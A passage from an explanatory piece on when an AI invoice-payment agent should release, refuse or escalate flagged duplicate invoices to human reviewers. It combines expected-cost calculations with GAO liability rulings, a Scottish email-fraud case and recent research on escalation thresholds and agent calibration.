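The U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies* also allows a federal agency to check only a statistical sample of its bills if this saves money. An official who relies on the sample in good faith isn't liable for a bill that nobody checked, as long as the official and the agency try to recover the loss. GAO's test compares the cost of checking every bill with the cost of checking the sample plus the expected losses on the rest.

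GAO has even accepted sampling after payment. In *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling*, it did not object to a General Services Administration plan to pay utility bills quickly and examine them later, but it asked for more checking where the government's risk was greater. The 1974 ruling likewise allowed lighter monthly checks because a full audit at the end of each contract would correct any mistakes. Checking afterwards makes most sense when the money is easy to get back, for example from a supplier that bills every month and can deduct the error from its next bill.

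*Reengineering Effectiveness and the Redesign of Organizational Control* (Sia and Neo, 1997), a case study of Singapore's tax authority, warns that organisations can take on excessive risk if they reduce checking without redesigning their other controls. An agent that pays invoices without human approval would at least need tight permissions and a person assigned to sample its payments.

### The expected cost of one flag

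When software flags an invoice, the company can release the payment automatically, refuse it automatically or ask a person to review it. The expected costs are:

- **Release:** *pL*
- **Refusal:** (1 − *p*)*D*
- **Review:** *w* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*eD*

Here *p* is the chance the invoice is a duplicate, *L* is the loss the company never recovers, *D* is the cost of refusing a valid invoice, and *w* is the cost of the review. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the duplicates and wrongly refuses a share *e* of the valid invoices.

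Suppose a quarter of flags are right and Acme's invoice is for $4,000. If the company recovers nine in ten such payments, *L* is $400. Let *D* be $60, *w* $5 and *e* 2%. Releasing the payment costs 0.25 × $400 = $100 on average, and refusing it costs 0.75 × $60 = $45. If Ortiz catches 80% of duplicates, review costs

$5 + 0.25 × 0.2 × $400 + 0.75 × 0.02 × $60 = $25.90

If Ortiz catches only 30%, review costs $75.90. That is less than releasing every flagged payment would cost, but more than refusing them all.

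| Case | Release | Refusal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 80% | $100 | $45 | $25.90 |
| Reviewer catches 30% | $100 | $45 | $75.90 |
| Reviewer catches 80%, but only 1.5% of flags are right | $6 | $59.10 | $7.38 |
| Reviewer catches 80%, but the company never recovers the money | $1,000 | $45 | $205.90 |

In the first case, review is cheaper than refusal only if the reviewer catches at least 61% of the duplicates. Reviewers may not reach that rate. The managers who checked AI drafts and the fraud analysts both fell short of it, though volunteers with the best evidence screen did better. A company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate with seeded tests.

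The third case uses the precision of Richmond's search for the 2023 financial year. With so many false flags, releasing a flagged payment is slightly cheaper than reviewing it. For an 80% reviewer and the original $400 loss, review is the cheapest option when between about 2% and 39% of flags are correct. For a 30% reviewer, that range narrows to between 5% and 16%.

In the last case, where the loss is large and unrecoverable, refusing the invoice is better than sending it to a person. A reviewer who misses a fifth of the duplicates leaves an expected loss of $200, while refusal costs only $45. Ortiz would have to catch 96% of duplicates to do better. Review becomes the better choice if refusing a valid bill is also expensive. If Acme would stop deliveries and *D* were $600, refusal would cost $450 and review $214. So the usual advice to send large invoices to a person assumes that wrongly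 refusing one does serious harm, or that the person checks very well.

#### When should the agent ask?

Several recent papers use similar calculations to decide when software should hand a case to a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent should act alone only if its chance of being wrong is no more than the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. If the person's time costs $5 and an error costs $400, that limit is 1.25%, so the agent needs to be at least 98.75% sure.

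That rule doesn't count the person's own mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds them, and finds that review is better than acceptance only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the chance that the software is right, *r* is the chance that an error remains after review, and *c* is the cost of the review. If 5% of reviewed payments are still wrong, the limit in the same example falls to 93.75%. The worse the reviewer is, the more the agent should do alone. Both rules compare a person's review only with acting on the software's answer, so neither asks whether it would be cheaper to refuse every doubtful invoice.

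### What the sum leaves out

A hold delays Acme's money but can end with a phone call, while a final refusal leaves a real debt unpaid. The $60 cost of refusal is believable only if the supplier can easily get the decision reopened, which requires someone to handle the complaint. Automatic refusal may therefore only postpone the human decision. A sensible compromise is for software to place the hold and for a person to decide on any refusal that the supplier disputes.

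The calculation also treats every wrong refusal as equally harmful. But a supplier may accept the first one and raise its prices after the fifth, and a small supplier may need the payment to cover wages.

The cost of review also includes the delay to other invoices. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how much each extra minute of checking delays the rest of the queue. In the first case above, *w* could rise from $5 to about $24 before automatic refusal became cheaper. It could rise that much on a busy afternoon, when some of the other invoices waiting for Ortiz are nearly overdue.

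Deliberate fraud changes *p*, because thieves who learn which flagged invoices a company releases automatically will send more like them. The old value of *p* will then be too low.

Averages also hide rare, very large losses, such as Richmond's $5.09 million wire transfer. If a payment that size has a one in 10,000 chance of being a duplicate, the expected loss is only $509, but a small company might not survive the actual loss. It could reasonably require two people to approve every payment that large, even if the expected loss alone wouldn't justify it.

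### Who answers for a wrong payment?

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* requires an official who certifies a payment to repay it if it was improper because the certificate was inaccurate or misleading. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can excuse an official who relied on official records and couldn't have discovered the mistake with reasonable diligence.

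GAO's *Comments on NSF Employee's Indebtedness Waiver* (1994) describes a mistaken payment approved by an officer who had little time to check it. A National Science Foundation employee had recorded the code for the Aerospace Research Corporation instead of the one for the Aerospace Corporation, so the payment system retrieved the wrong firm's name and address. The certifying officer handled 3,000 to 4,000 payments a month, and the agency's procedure was to check only the amounts. The agency paid $115,691 to the wrong company, which later filed for bankruptcy.

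GAO excused the officer because examining the papers for every payment would have been an "undue burden". At four minutes each, it would have taken at least 200 hours a month.

This seems to conflict with the 1974 ruling, which said that pressure of work is no excuse. The rulings may differ because the officer followed an approved procedure and had no reason to suspect the system. GAO was less forgiving in *Clarence Maddox*, about a court official who approved bottled water for employees and claimed not to know whom it was for. The court could properly buy water for jurors, but the vouchers showed that this water was charged to a different account, which was a reason to doubt the payments.

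A duplicate flag is also a reason to doubt an invoice. By this logic, Ortiz should answer for dismissing a flag without reading it, but not for approving a routine-looking duplicate that the software never flagged. Responsibility is less clear if Ortiz opened the flag and the screen didn't show the delivery record. None of the cases behind this reasoning involved an AI agent, and the federal rule doesn't apply to private companies.

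#### Sharing the responsibility

Staff at JFMIP, a US government body that worked to improve financial management, studied 36 payment systems or subsystems and found that approvers depended on computers and on many other people. JFMIP's report, *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, called it "unrealistic" to hold only the approvers accountable.

The report proposed that each agency appoint a "System Assurance Officer". The people in charge of a payment system's design, data entry and operation would regularly confirm to this officer that their part was working. If the system became unreliable, the officer would have to certify its payments personally until someone fixed it. A company with an invoice agent could copy this by holding whoever sets the duplicate rules and the reviewers' workload responsible for the mistakes those choices cause.

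#### A company that sued its employee

In private companies, the employer usually bears the loss. One Scottish publisher tried to recover its loss from an employee, Patricia Reilly, a credit controller whose main job was collecting money from customers. A fraudster had impersonated the managing director by email and asked her to arrange payments totalling £193,250. The bank recovered about £85,000, and the company sued Reilly for the rest.

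The judgment in *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly* (Summers, 2019) describes several people who could have stopped the fraud. Reilly's line manager, who was about to go on holiday, processed the first payment in about two minutes and clicked through the bank's fraud warning. Reilly didn't read the warning on a later payment either. The bank's fraud team flagged one of the last payments as suspicious, but a bank manager released it after Reilly confirmed making it. There was no evidence that the bank manager had asked Reilly about the concerns in the warning.

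The judge decided that Reilly hadn't breached her duty of care by missing the fraud or the warning, partly because the two people she could have asked were away. He found that she had moved money between accounts without authority, but not that this made her liable for the loss. The company appealed and lost. According to Scottish Legal News' *Publishing company defrauded of over £193,000 fail to appeal decision*, the appeal court noted that she was "neither trained nor experienced" in paying creditors. The court also said that employers can generally insure against such losses, while few employees do.

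Reilly won her case, but the company had dismissed her, and she told the BBC that she had been unable to earn a living for four years (*Employee who fell for £200k email scam*). The fraud wasn't a false invoice, and one Scottish case can't settle the law elsewhere, but it shows that a mistake can seriously harm a reviewer even if a court finds that somebody else should have prevented it.

### Do better agents still need a gate?

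Better agents weaken the case for reviewing ordinary invoices because more of their flags are right and they miss fewer duplicates. In the worked example, if 90% of flags are right, automatically refusing flagged invoices costs $6 each, compared with about $77 for an 80% reviewer. If an invoice the agent clears has a one in 1,000 chance of being a duplicate, releasing it costs 40 cents on average, far less than the $5 review. People would then mainly review invoices the agent is uncertain about.

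This works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate. *Act or Escalate?* shows that costs rise as an agent becomes systematically over- or underconfident. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an organisation shouldn't give an AI more authority just because it reports more confidence while the tested evidence and the recommendation stay the same. Before relying on a reported confidence of 99%, the organisation should check that the agent was right on about 99 of every 100 similar invoices.

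Even an AI with a good record can fail when conditions change. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) studied a model in which people fully trust an AI whenever it is confident, and warned that such trust would be dangerous in practice because the AI can fail in unexpected ways. A new invoice format or type of fraud could cause such a failure in accounts payable.

As finance agents improve, companies also tend to give them more authority, which strengthens the case for requiring human approval at some steps. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) argues that the biggest risk from a finance agent is that it may have the power to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, rather than that it makes things up. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 invoices is still dangerous if that mistake is to replace a supplier's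 bank details, because every later payment to that supplier would go to the wrong account.

The decisions reserved for people should probably change as agents get better. A person who no longer reads each $400 bill could spend the time confirming new suppliers and changed bank details, releasing very large payments and approving changes to the agent's own permissions. Van der Merwe suggests reviewing the list of human decisions every six months, to match Microsoft's release schedule. At each review, a company could let the agent handle one more type of invoice it has already tested the agent on, and return a type to human approval if later checks find too many mistakes.
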